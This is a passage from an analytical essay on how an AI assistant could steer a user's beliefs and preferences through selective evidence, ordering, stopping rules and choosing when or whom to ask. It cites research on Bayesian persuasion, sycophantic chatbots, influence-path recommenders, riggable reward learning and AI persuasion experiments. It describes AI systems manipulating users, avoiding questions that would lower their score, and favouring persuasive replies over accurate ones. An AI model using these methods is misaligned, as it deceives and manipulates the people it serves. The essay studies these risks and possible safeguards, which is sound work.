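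The selection rule therefore avoids the dilemma to the extent that an engineer can specify accuracy and relevance without consulting the preferences the system may be changing. That is easier for rents than for the question of what makes life in a small town worthwhile. An average rent figure is either correct or not, but people who love the coast and people who love the theatre may disagree about which essay best answers the second question. A developer who settles this disagreement for the assistant has some influence over what Ruth comes to want, even if the assistant follows Ruth's rule perfectly.

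## How chosen evidence can steer even a careful reasoner

In the example, a true report about a cover-up converts Bob only by stipulation. A defender of process endorsement could object that a careful reader would be harder to move, because she would remember that cover-ups make better stories than false alarms and give each report only the weight it deserved. If true evidence can only help such a reader, Ruth had good reason to accept it in advance, and how the assistant chose it would matter much less. A theorem in decision theory comes close to proving that true evidence can only help such a reader.

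### Why free evidence should not hurt

The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. It concerns someone who can either act now or look at some free evidence first. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that, by her own present estimate, looking first is never worse than acting now, and it is better if there is any chance that the evidence will change her decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

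Suppose Ruth thinks it 40% likely that life on the coast would suit her. She values moving at 10 if it would suit her and at 0 if it would not, and she values staying at 5 either way. If she decides today, moving is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she stays. But suppose she can first find out for certain whether the coast would suit her. She will then move if the answer is yes and stay if it is no, which is worth

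0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

The general proof, which Schwarz sets out step by step in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, makes the same comparison. Someone who decides now has to choose one act for all the results the evidence might have, while someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result. She cannot expect to do worse by looking, because she could always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extends the theorem to evidence that only makes a claim more or less probable.

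A related rule is that a careful reasoner's present belief must equal the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. Ruth has a 40% chance of becoming certain that the coast would suit her and a 60% chance of becoming certain that it would not, so her average later confidence is 40%, the same as her present confidence. If she expected the evidence to leave her 70% confident on average, she should already be more confident than she is.

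This is a strong argument for endorsing evidence as a process. Ruth can know that learning something will be worthwhile for her without foreseeing what she will learn.

### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms points out that the proof depends on several assumptions. Gathering the evidence must not change the situation. It does in a film where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The person must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner has no reason to want results if she expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that makes her believe the opposite of any result. The proof also uses a standard decision theory in which a person's choice is not evidence about the state of the world. Skyrms shows that the theorem can fail in a rival theory that treats choices as such evidence.

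Schwarz adds a more ordinary exception. Someone is looking forward to a crime novel and is offered a free summary that reveals the villain. If she read the summary, she would then rather read a biography, so she sensibly refuses it.

For Ruth, the most important assumption is that her values stay the same. Schwarz states it in his version of the proof, and Skyrms builds it into the notation by scoring acts with the same utility function before and after the evidence. Suppose Ruth learns nothing from the nurse's essay about whether the coast would suit her as she is, but it gives her such a taste for mornings by the harbour that she comes to value moving at 8, and she moves. She used to value moving at 4 and staying at 5, so she has lost 1 by her earlier values and gained 3 by her new ones. The theorem gives no way to choose between these assessments, so it cannot show that she was right to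 read the essay.

The rule about averages also covers only beliefs. A person can rationally expect to like something more next year than now, as people learning about wine often do.

The theorem therefore supports endorsing evidence about facts, but not whatever that evidence does to one's wants. An assistant that influenced only Ruth's beliefs could still change her wants indirectly, because her beliefs determine what she tries next. If it convinces her that she would enjoy a small town, she may move to one, and living there may change what she wants.

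### The prosecutor and the judge

Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none, but it doesn't establish who benefits when another party designs the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study this using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The prosecutor and judge both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The judge convicts if that probability is at least 50% after seeing the evidence.

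The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. If 30 out of every 100 defendants are guilty, his best plan is an investigation that flags all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
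|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. Nobody has lied to her, and she makes no error in reasoning. She even knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The evidence has not made her worse off, which is consistent with Good's theorem. But the prosecutor gets all the benefit, because a flag only brings the case to the point where convicting is as good for her as acquitting.

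An assistant could treat Ruth the same way. Suppose it earned a fee whenever a user moved, and it offered a questionnaire that gave the result "go" to every user the coast would suit and to three sevenths of the others. Suppose also that the coast would suit 30 users in 100, and that each user moved if her chance of being suited was at least 50%. Then 60 would move, and half of them would regret it. This could happen even if the assistant published the questionnaire's error rates.

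Some honest discouragement makes such a design more effective. The prosecutor's investigation clears 40 defendants, all of them innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a model is not for them, which makes the remaining customers more willing to buy. In their model, the seller's best design leaves buyers no better off than if they had not bought. Advising some people to stay in the city would not show that Ruth's assistant was impartial.

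### A limit on persuasion

The rule about average beliefs puts a ceiling on what the prosecutor can achieve. Suppose a careful reasoner gives a claim probability p, and someone wants to raise this to q or more. Let r be the chance of success. The successful cases contribute at least r × q to her average later belief, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average must equal p,

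r ≤ p/q.

For the judge, the ceiling is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which the prosecutor's plan reaches exactly. Someone who starts out 10% confident can reach 90% at most one time in nine. The ceiling applies to a long series of essays as well as to a single essay.

No choice of evidence can raise a careful reasoner's confidence on average. The prosecutor gains only because the judge's decision is all or nothing, so she treats a defendant who is 50% likely to be guilty the same as one who is certainly guilty. If an assistant's score rose in direct proportion to Ruth's confidence that she should move, choosing evidence would not raise its average score. If the assistant were instead rewarded when she signed a lease, it could gain a great deal by making her just confident enough to sign.

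The judge could protect herself by demanding more proof. If she announced that she would convict only when at least 90% sure of guilt, and the prosecutor believed her, his best investigation would flag the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 of the innocent ones. Her verdicts would then be right about 97% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if a judge could commit to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, the prosecutor would have to reveal everything. Ruth could tell the assistant that she will not move unless she is nearly sure, though she might then miss a good move if the available evidence could never make her that sure.

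Another source of evidence would also help. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that even a little more information would benefit the judge, because she is exactly torn when she sees a flag. Ruth could talk to someone in the town whom the assistant did not choose.

There is no such limit on the chance that a process will leave her loving the sea, however little she cares for it at the start.

### Readers who do not allow for selection

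The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor's investigation works, but most readers know much less about how their evidence reached them. Suppose ten equally strong studies test the claim that people are happier after leaving a city, and five support it while five count against it. Each favourable study is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, and each unfavourable one is half as likely. A reader starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1. If she sees only the five favourable studies and takes them at face value, she doubles the odds five times and reaches 32 to 1, or about 0.97. If she sees all ten, the other five halve the odds five times and return her to 0.50.

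Every study she saw was real and her arithmetic was correct, but she treated the five as if nobody had picked them. The confidence of a reader who allowed for selection could rise from 0.50 to 0.97 at most about 52% of the time. That limit doesn't hold for a reader who ignores selection, and an assistant with enough studies to choose from could bring such a reader to 0.97 almost every time, even if the claim were false.

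Tobacco companies relied on this kind of mistake. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a pamphlet that a committee set up by the industry sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954. The pamphlet emphasized favourable research on smoking and questioned the rest. To see whether this method could work by itself, Weatherall and his colleagues simulated scientists comparing two treatments, one that succeeds half the time and one that is slightly better. Policy makers, who start out doubting the better treatment, hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist. The propagandist passes on only real results that happen to favour the worse treatment.

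Under many of the settings tested, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. The propagandist did well when the treatments differed only slightly and the studies were small, because small studies often favor the worse treatment by chance. If the better treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will show it succeeding less than half the time. With 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in a thousand will. Listening to more scientists protected policy makers. But if each policy maker listened to a fixed number, adding scientists to the field often helped the propagandist by providing more misleading results to pass on. Sharing other people's results selectively was often more effective than paying for new studies and publishing only the convenient ones.

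The simulation shows that someone can mislead people without producing a single false result, even if those people update correctly on what they see. It does not show that this happened with tobacco. Its policy makers naively fail to discount what the propagandist sends, and they may count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the results were similar overall.

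Ruth's question is unusually easy for a propagandist to exploit. Each account of leaving the city covers only one person's experience, and the accounts support conflicting conclusions. An assistant choosing from four hundred such essays could make a persuasive case for nearly any conclusion.

Showing both sides is not enough to prevent this. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a "fair" journalist who passes on one result for each treatment in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if they had seen every result, and fair reporting never made them more accurate than two randomly chosen results would have. The description Ruth might have endorsed has a similar weakness, because it promises her the best case for staying and the best case for leaving. If nine movers in ten were glad they went, one essay from each side would make the question look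 evenly balanced. The assistant should also tell her how common each experience is, if anyone knows.

A chatbot can have the same effect without favouring any conclusion. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. In each round, the chatbot receives two new facts, each somewhat more likely to point towards the truth than away from it. One version never lies but picks the fact that best supports what the user has just said. If early chance leads her towards the false answer, she voices it more often, and the chatbot gives her more facts that fit it. Some users who did not suspect that the chatbot was selecting facts this way became at least 99% confident of the falsehood, although this happened less often than with a chatbot that could invent facts.

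The users were simulated and updated their beliefs perfectly, but from a mistaken picture of the chatbot, so the result does not show how often real people would be misled. It does mean that Ruth's assistant could lead her to a false belief about the coast just by favouring facts that agreed with her latest mood, even if nobody wanted her to move.

### Whether disclosing the selection rule is enough

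A natural remedy is for the assistant to tell Ruth how it chooses studies. If she knows that it sends only favourable ones, she can allow for those it left out. In the ten-study example, this would bring her estimate from 0.97 back to 0.50.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) show mathematically in *Strategic Sample Selection* that for some kinds of random error, including error that follows a bell curve, evidence can become more informative when the reader knows that someone has selected it. An everyday case suggests how this can happen. If Ruth knows that an essay is the strongest argument for moving that the assistant could find among four hundred, and she finds it weak, she has learned more than she would from a weak essay picked at random.

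But she needs to know how many studies exist as well as the rule for selecting them. Suppose she is told that the assistant sends every favourable study and nothing else, and she receives five. If only five studies exist, she should be 97% confident. If there are ten, she should be at 50%, and if there are twenty, she should be at about 0.1%, because the other fifteen must be unfavourable. A notice that read "We select studies that support moving" would be true, but she couldn't use it to tell these cases apart.

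People also tend to correct too little for selective evidence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender saw signals about a hidden value and could show a receiver a limited number of them. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wanted to guess correctly. The limit was either one or three signals, and the pool ranged from the limit up to fifty. Both players knew these numbers. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but their guesses were still too high. In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers did not become more sceptical about what a sender had left out, although senders expected them to.

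The receivers in Farina and colleagues' study knew how much evidence the sender had to choose from. The researchers point out that readers in many real settings do not know this, and Ruth rarely would. Some senders in the study also chose not to show misleadingly good signals when the hidden value was low. A system that only maximizes a score would not hold back in this way unless its developer designed it to.

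Their theory also shows that a receiver learns less from the signals a sender discloses as the pool they are chosen from grows. If a sender can show only a few signals from an enormous pool, it can nearly always find excellent ones, so even a perfectly sceptical receiver learns almost nothing from them. Requiring the sender to fill every available slot helps little, because a sender with plenty of favourable evidence already does so. An assistant that can search the whole internet for five essays a week is close to this extreme.

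Chandra and colleagues tested disclosure in their simulation by giving the user an accurate idea of how the chatbot might flatter her. This made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it. The rule about averages limits the remaining risk for an ideal reasoner whose picture of the chatbot is right. If she starts at even odds, her chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the degrees of flattery she considers possible. Real people may do much worse. The paper mentions two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to be drawn in.

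Even a reader who made every correction perfectly would be no better off than the judge, who knew the selection rule, the error rates and the prosecutor's motive, and still gained nothing from the investigation. Disclosure helps a reader interpret the evidence she gets, but someone else still chooses it. To gain more from the evidence, she needs some control over that choice, an independent source, or to have it made by someone who gains nothing from her decision.

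Disclosure helps Ruth most if it comes before she acts. If she learned only in the fifth month that the assistant had sent her the most contented movers it could find, she could lower her estimate of how many movers are happy, but she would already have spent two weeks in the town because of the old estimate.

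## How order, stopping and the choice of experiences can steer preferences

Ruth's assistant could strongly influence the preferences she ends up with even if it gave her a fair selection of evidence and used only the essays, conversations and visits she endorsed. It decides what she encounters first and when the process ends. It may also decide when to ask her what she wants, and each step can change what she will agree to next.

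### Putting experiences in order

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 records how much Ruth wants to leave the city, and she starts at 5. A sunny weekend by the sea adds 2. A long talk with a friend who draws out whatever Ruth is already inclined to feel doubles her distance from 5. If the weekend comes first, she moves to 7, and the talk then takes her to 9. If the talk comes first, she stays at 5 because there is no distance to double, and the weekend then takes her to 7.

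Order matters here because the effect of the talk depends on her preferences when she hears it. If every experience added or subtracted a fixed amount, she would end at the same place in any order. A careful reasoner's beliefs work this way. In the earlier example of ten studies, five doublings and five halvings of the odds bring her back to even odds in any order.

Balancing the material does not remove the effect. Suppose Ruth also spends a wet weekend in the same town, which subtracts 2.

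| Order | Ruth's position | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny weekend, talk, wet weekend | 5, 7, 9, 7 | 7 |
| Sunny weekend, wet weekend, talk | 5, 7, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Wet weekend, talk, sunny weekend | 5, 3, 1, 3 | 3 |

The assistant could show her the full list in advance and still choose which side of the middle she ends on.

Early experiences can also affect which later ones a person seeks out. *Path dependent preferences* (Hoeffler, Ariely and West, 2006) reports four studies in which people whose first experiences were favourable searched less, tried a narrower range of alternatives and developed their preferences less. If Ruth loves the first town she visits, she may never ask about a second. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people had to try fictitious goods to learn how much each was worth to them. They tried new goods less often as time went on,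 and never learned some of their preferences. An assistant that picks Ruth's first few experiences may therefore have more influence than one that joins her later.

Some engineers have designed recommenders to use order deliberately. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes one designed to lead a user to like a particular item by recommending a series of others first. In the paper's example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the target is *The Notebook*, a romance. The system first suggests *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, which another fan of *The Matrix* watched in that order. It then suggests *Titanic*, a romance by the same director, after which *The Notebook* seems a natural choice. The system also learns how impressionable each user is, and moves toward the target more gradually with people who resist new things.

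Zhu and colleagues tested this on records of people's film and music choices, with a random target for each user. Their system reached the target within 20 steps for 25.9% of the film users and 14.2% of the music users. Ordinary recommenders reached it for at most 0.6%. The researchers also tried a simpler method that picks, from the 50 items an ordinary recommender ranks highest, the one closest to the target. With one recommender, this raised the success rate on films from zero to 7.3%.

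The simpler method is relevant to Ruth's selection rule because it steers only by choosing among 50 items that all suit the user reasonably well. Ruth's assistant could do the same when several essays are equally accurate and relevant. But these tests were simulations that assumed users would accept every recommendation. The system counted as "reaching" the target once it recommended it, so the figures do not show that any real person came to like the target.

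Later designs make the steering more explicit. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) has a language model plan the series. The instructions require each item to be closely related to the one before, and forbid the model to recommend the target directly. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, reward a system for changing the user's tastes. At each step it earns

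(user's feedback) + λ × (distance from target before − distance after),

where the distance runs from the system's estimate of the user's preferences to a target it has set, and λ determines how much the movement counts. Their aim is benign, since they want less popular items to get a fairer share of attention without annoying anyone. But someone who had endorsed "recommendations that suit my tastes" might be satisfied with every item and never learn that the system was also earning points for moving those tastes.

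### Choosing when to stop

Suppose instead that the assistant cannot control how any item affects Ruth. Each essay or conversation moves her one step towards leaving or one step towards staying, with equal probability. The assistant stops as soon as she is three steps closer to leaving than when she began. Ruth gives up on the question only if she gets seven steps closer to staying.

She ends at +3 in 70% of cases. Since each step has an average effect of zero, her average position at the end must also be zero. If p is her chance of ending at +3, then

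3p − 7(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.7. The process takes 21 steps on average, or about a month at five items a week. The assistant does better with a more patient user. If Ruth gave up only at −27, it would succeed 90% of the time.

An auditor who looked only at averages would find nothing wrong. About 700 of 1,000 such users would end three steps closer to leaving and 300 would end seven steps closer to staying, so the average shift would be zero. Testing each item separately would not reveal the problem either, because every item pushes people in both directions equally often. The auditor would have to count how many users ended on each side, or check whether the assistant tended to stop when users were leaning towards the coast.

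A fixed end date removes the advantage. After exactly 21 items, Ruth would be as likely to lean towards staying as towards leaving, and she would have about a 33% chance of being at +3 or beyond.

These figures are calculated by assuming that preferences move in equal steps, which real preferences are unlikely to do. Stopping matters when something fixes Ruth's preference at that moment, for example if the assistant tells her that she seems to have made up her mind and she signs a lease the same week. It would matter little if her preference kept changing afterwards.

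### Choosing whom to ask

An assistant meant to serve Ruth's wishes has to learn them from somewhere, and it may be able to choose the source. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to optimize while already acting on what they have learned. In its main example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent, then adopts as its goal whichever career that parent names. A child who adopts banking scores 10 and one who adopts medicine scores 1, because banking is the easier goal.

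Whether the child can influence its own goal depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows about the parents | What choosing a parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to favour banking or medicine | Nothing, because both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, whatever the other would say | The odds stay even, but the choice decides the answer if the parents disagree | Unriggable, but influenceable |
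| The mother will say banking and the father will say medicine | It decides the career | Riggable |

In the riggable case, a child who wants a high score asks the mother. The child has not really learned anything, because they already knew both possible answers and chose which one to get.

In the formal definitions, each reward function scores everything that happens from start to finish. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent will learn, averaged over all the possibilities, does not depend on the agent's policy. This must hold from every point the agent could reach. A process is uninfluenceable if the world alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's experience only supplies evidence about the world. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

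P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can affect h, and so what it finds out, but they cannot affect P(R | μ).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is not true, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average result, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.

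An unriggable process can still go badly wrong, as their chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white and want white to win, or play black and want black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Like the assistant's stopping rule, the swap leaves the average unchanged. The chance that the agent will want white to win is still a half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent always wants its opponent to win, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

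Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an option that earns less reward by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up pursuing. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet by a banker's standard, asking the father would be worth 10 and asking the mother 9, and by a doctor's, they would be worth 1 and 0. So asking the mother is worse by either standard, and the child knows this beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, but that for any riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions would make the best policy do so.

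They also trained simple programs to play out the example on a small grid. Reaching a pile of money was worth 10 to a banker, reaching a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move cost 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program learned not to ask. Until it asked, it was scored as half a banker, which made the money worth 5, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9. Scored as the doctor its parents would have chosen, it got −0.1. A program that acted on the answer it knew it would get could have scored 0.9 by going to the stethoscope.

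For the same reason, an assistant could avoid asking Ruth whether she wants to continue if it expected her answer to lower its score. It could also choose when to ask, since she might say one thing on the train home from the coast and another after a good evening at the theatre. If the assistant treated whichever answer it got as her settled wish, these two moods would correspond to the parents.

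Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under different circumstances. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize whatever reward will be written in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write in a reward that is easy to get. But it gains nothing by doing so if its goal is the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on. More generally, a developer picks a default policy, and the agent must maximize the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother. An agent with this kind of goal that already knew she would say "banker" went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary program asked her first, because its goal was not set until she answered, and scored 9.5.

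The remedy requires developers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for Ruth, who should be free to add questions and change her instructions as she learns more.

Doing nothing would be a poor default for Ruth's assistant, because she asked it to help her discover new wants. A better default might be an assistant that follows her written selection rule and breaks ties at random. Her new wants would then count to the extent that this process would have produced them without steering. But the system would have to estimate where the process would have led, and Ruth endorsed a process because she could not foresee its outcome. The system could consider many possible outcomes, but an outsider would struggle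 to check whether it had weighed them fairly.

### Changing the person who endorses

If endorsement had to be renewed, the assistant would have to keep asking Ruth, but her answers may change as she does. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the writer Scott Alexander describes an extreme case. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will turn him into a murderer, and he refuses. The person then offers him the same sum to take a pill that will make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he will still be a pacifist and can give the money to charity.

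The offer is repeated. Gandhi at first thinks five pills would be safe, because he is sure he would still follow his ideals with 95% of his pacifism. But by the time he decides on the sixth pill, he already has only 95% of it, so he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. If each Gandhi accepts a self up to 5% more murderous than he is, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets.

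Asking for Gandhi's endorsement before every pill does not stop him, because he gives it every time. It may even help the change happen by dividing it into steps small enough for him to accept. If someone offered him ten pills at once before he had taken any, he would refuse.

The outcome depends on whether his tolerance for further change stays the same as he changes. If each Gandhi accepted only half as much further change as the one before, in steps of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, he would always keep more than 90% of his pacifism. Renewed endorsement can therefore protect people who grow warier as they move away from where they began. It fails for people who get used to each change and judge the next one from there, and Ruth would find it hard to know in advance which she would do.

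A fixed limit works better for Gandhi. Alexander suggests that he could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is useful because the later Gandhi will want to move the limit to 90%. If the assistant were in charge of Ruth's limits and moved them whenever she agreed, they would protect her much less, since its influence might have produced her agreement.

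But a fixed limit could be worse for Ruth than for Gandhi. He learns nothing about murder from his pills, so he has no reason to think that the later Gandhi knows better. Ruth might discover in the third month that she had been going to the theatre mainly out of habit. If she could not go past a limit she set in the first week, she would be bound by a judgment she made when she knew least. She could instead have the process pause at the limit and consider the whole change since the first week, perhaps with a friend who knew her then. This would reveal a gradual change that she had not noticed, though it would not stop her if she had come to think, like the 95% Gandhi, that her old standards were too strict.

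### Steering that nobody intends

The recommenders designed to lead people to a target serve a purpose that somebody chose, but steering can also arise without such a purpose. A prediction is performative if making it helps bring about what it predicts, as the streaming service's guess did in Villiger's example. Ammann uses this idea to explain how AI systems could change people's values illegitimately. A company with little influence can improve its predictions only by learning more from past behaviour, while one with a lot of influence can also change people's behaviour so that it fits the predictions. Ammann draws on work by Hardt and colleagues, who call a company's capacity to change its users in this way its performative power.

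She gives the example of an assistant that has to guess what its user wants to eat. It could guess right more often if the user stopped trying new dishes and always wanted a burger and fries. The assistant could bring this about without malice, because a narrower taste improves its score.

Not every recommender gains by making people predictable. Many choose only the item that someone is most likely to click on now, without considering how she will behave later. Clickbait can get that click and leave her harder to predict. If such a system makes everyone's tastes more alike, it does so as a side effect. A system that plans over many steps, however, may learn to change people because the change improves its later results. Ammann accepts that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from the businesses that use these systems, because they profit from predictable customers.

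A system can sometimes steer preferences without looking ahead. Suppose it earns a higher score the more Ruth wants to leave, and considers only the next step. It compares the sunny weekend, which would take her to 7, with the talk, which would leave her at 5. It picks the weekend, and the talk then takes her to 9, so the system has used the more effective order without planning it.

A harmful stopping rule can also look innocent. For example, a developer might tell the assistant to finish when the user says she has reached a decision. If Ruth tends to announce a decision as soon as she feels slightly drawn to the coast, but needs much more persuading before she announces that she will stay, the rule will favour the coast even though nobody intended it to. A program needs hardly any sophistication to choose a convenient source, provided its objective rewards that choice. The program that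 avoided asking the parents had only 36 possible states to keep track of.

What a person endorses may drift without an optimizer, since friends and cities change people too. A recommender can speed up this drift by adapting to the person as she changes. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a loop in which users' preferences shift towards what the system recommends, and the system then adapts to the new preferences. The paper reports simulations of when this happens and tests of ways to prevent it on a large video service. Showing people less potentially objectionable content raised their engagement by up to 2%, so weakening the loop need not reduce engagement.

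Experiments with real people suggest that a short exposure to slanted recommendations has little effect on opinions. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) built a site resembling YouTube and ran three experiments with 7,851 people, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. One version mostly recommended videos from the same side as the one just watched, while another offered an equal mix of both sides. The slanted version changed which videos people chose and how long they spent on the site, but barely changed their views on the policies.

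This is good evidence that an evening of one-sided videos will not transform most viewers, but it is weaker evidence about Ruth. Participants watched no more than five videos in a single session, and Liu and colleagues say their design does not address long exposure or unusually susceptible people. The slanted site also did not learn which videos changed each viewer's mind, whereas an assistant could spend four months learning what influences Ruth.

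## What experiments show when AI systems persuade by evidence and argument

The site that mostly recommended videos from one side could only choose what people watched next, whereas a chatbot can also answer their objections and write a new argument in under a second. Researchers have now had chatbots argue with tens of thousands of people, mostly about public policy and conspiracy theories. In most of these experiments, they told the chatbot to persuade people of a given conclusion, often with facts. Ruth endorsed evidence and argument as channels, but she would have refused a selection rule that favours whatever supports a chosen conclusion. The experiments show how far people's views move when a system uses those channels with such a rule.

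### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. They told each model to argue for a particular stance and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

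They also compared eight approaches by giving the models different instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, the most of any approach. Some well-known techniques did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. The facts-and-evidence approach is also the one that people like Ruth would most readily endorse.

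Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Differences in this number, which they call information density, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between their experimental conditions. Among models that companies had trained for public release, the figure was 75%. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, so they do not measure how much facts contributed to any one person's change of mind.

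Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but models often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other methods. The false claims may not be why the models were more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

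One of the experiments resembled the case of the nurse's essay, which Ruth's assistant chose because it had made similar readers keener to move. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With openly available models, this raised the average effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

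This experiment shows that a developer can build the selection rule Ruth would have refused, and that it works. Someone reading the replies one at a time would have little chance of detecting the rule, because she would never see the other eleven candidate replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that GPT-4o moved people 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word text, and that the advantage was 52% for a larger model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that neither interactive messages nor messages customized to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The advantage of conversation may therefore depend on how researchers set it up, though Hackenburg and colleagues' samples were very large.

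### Comparing chatbots with expert persuaders

People already face skilled persuasion from other people, so it matters whether AI systems are better at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several commercial models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's views on policy, compared with a neutral chat about an unrelated topic.

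| Persuader | Average effect (points out of 100) | How far behind AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

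The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over the coached debaters. That advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information the AI can produce.

That is a different danger from the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, where the prosecutor designs a single investigation and the judge understands it perfectly. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot check most of them, let alone work out what the chatbot left out. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why quantity persuades. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the number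 of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The effect extended to charitable giving. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI that described what donations achieve raised it by 21.3 pence.

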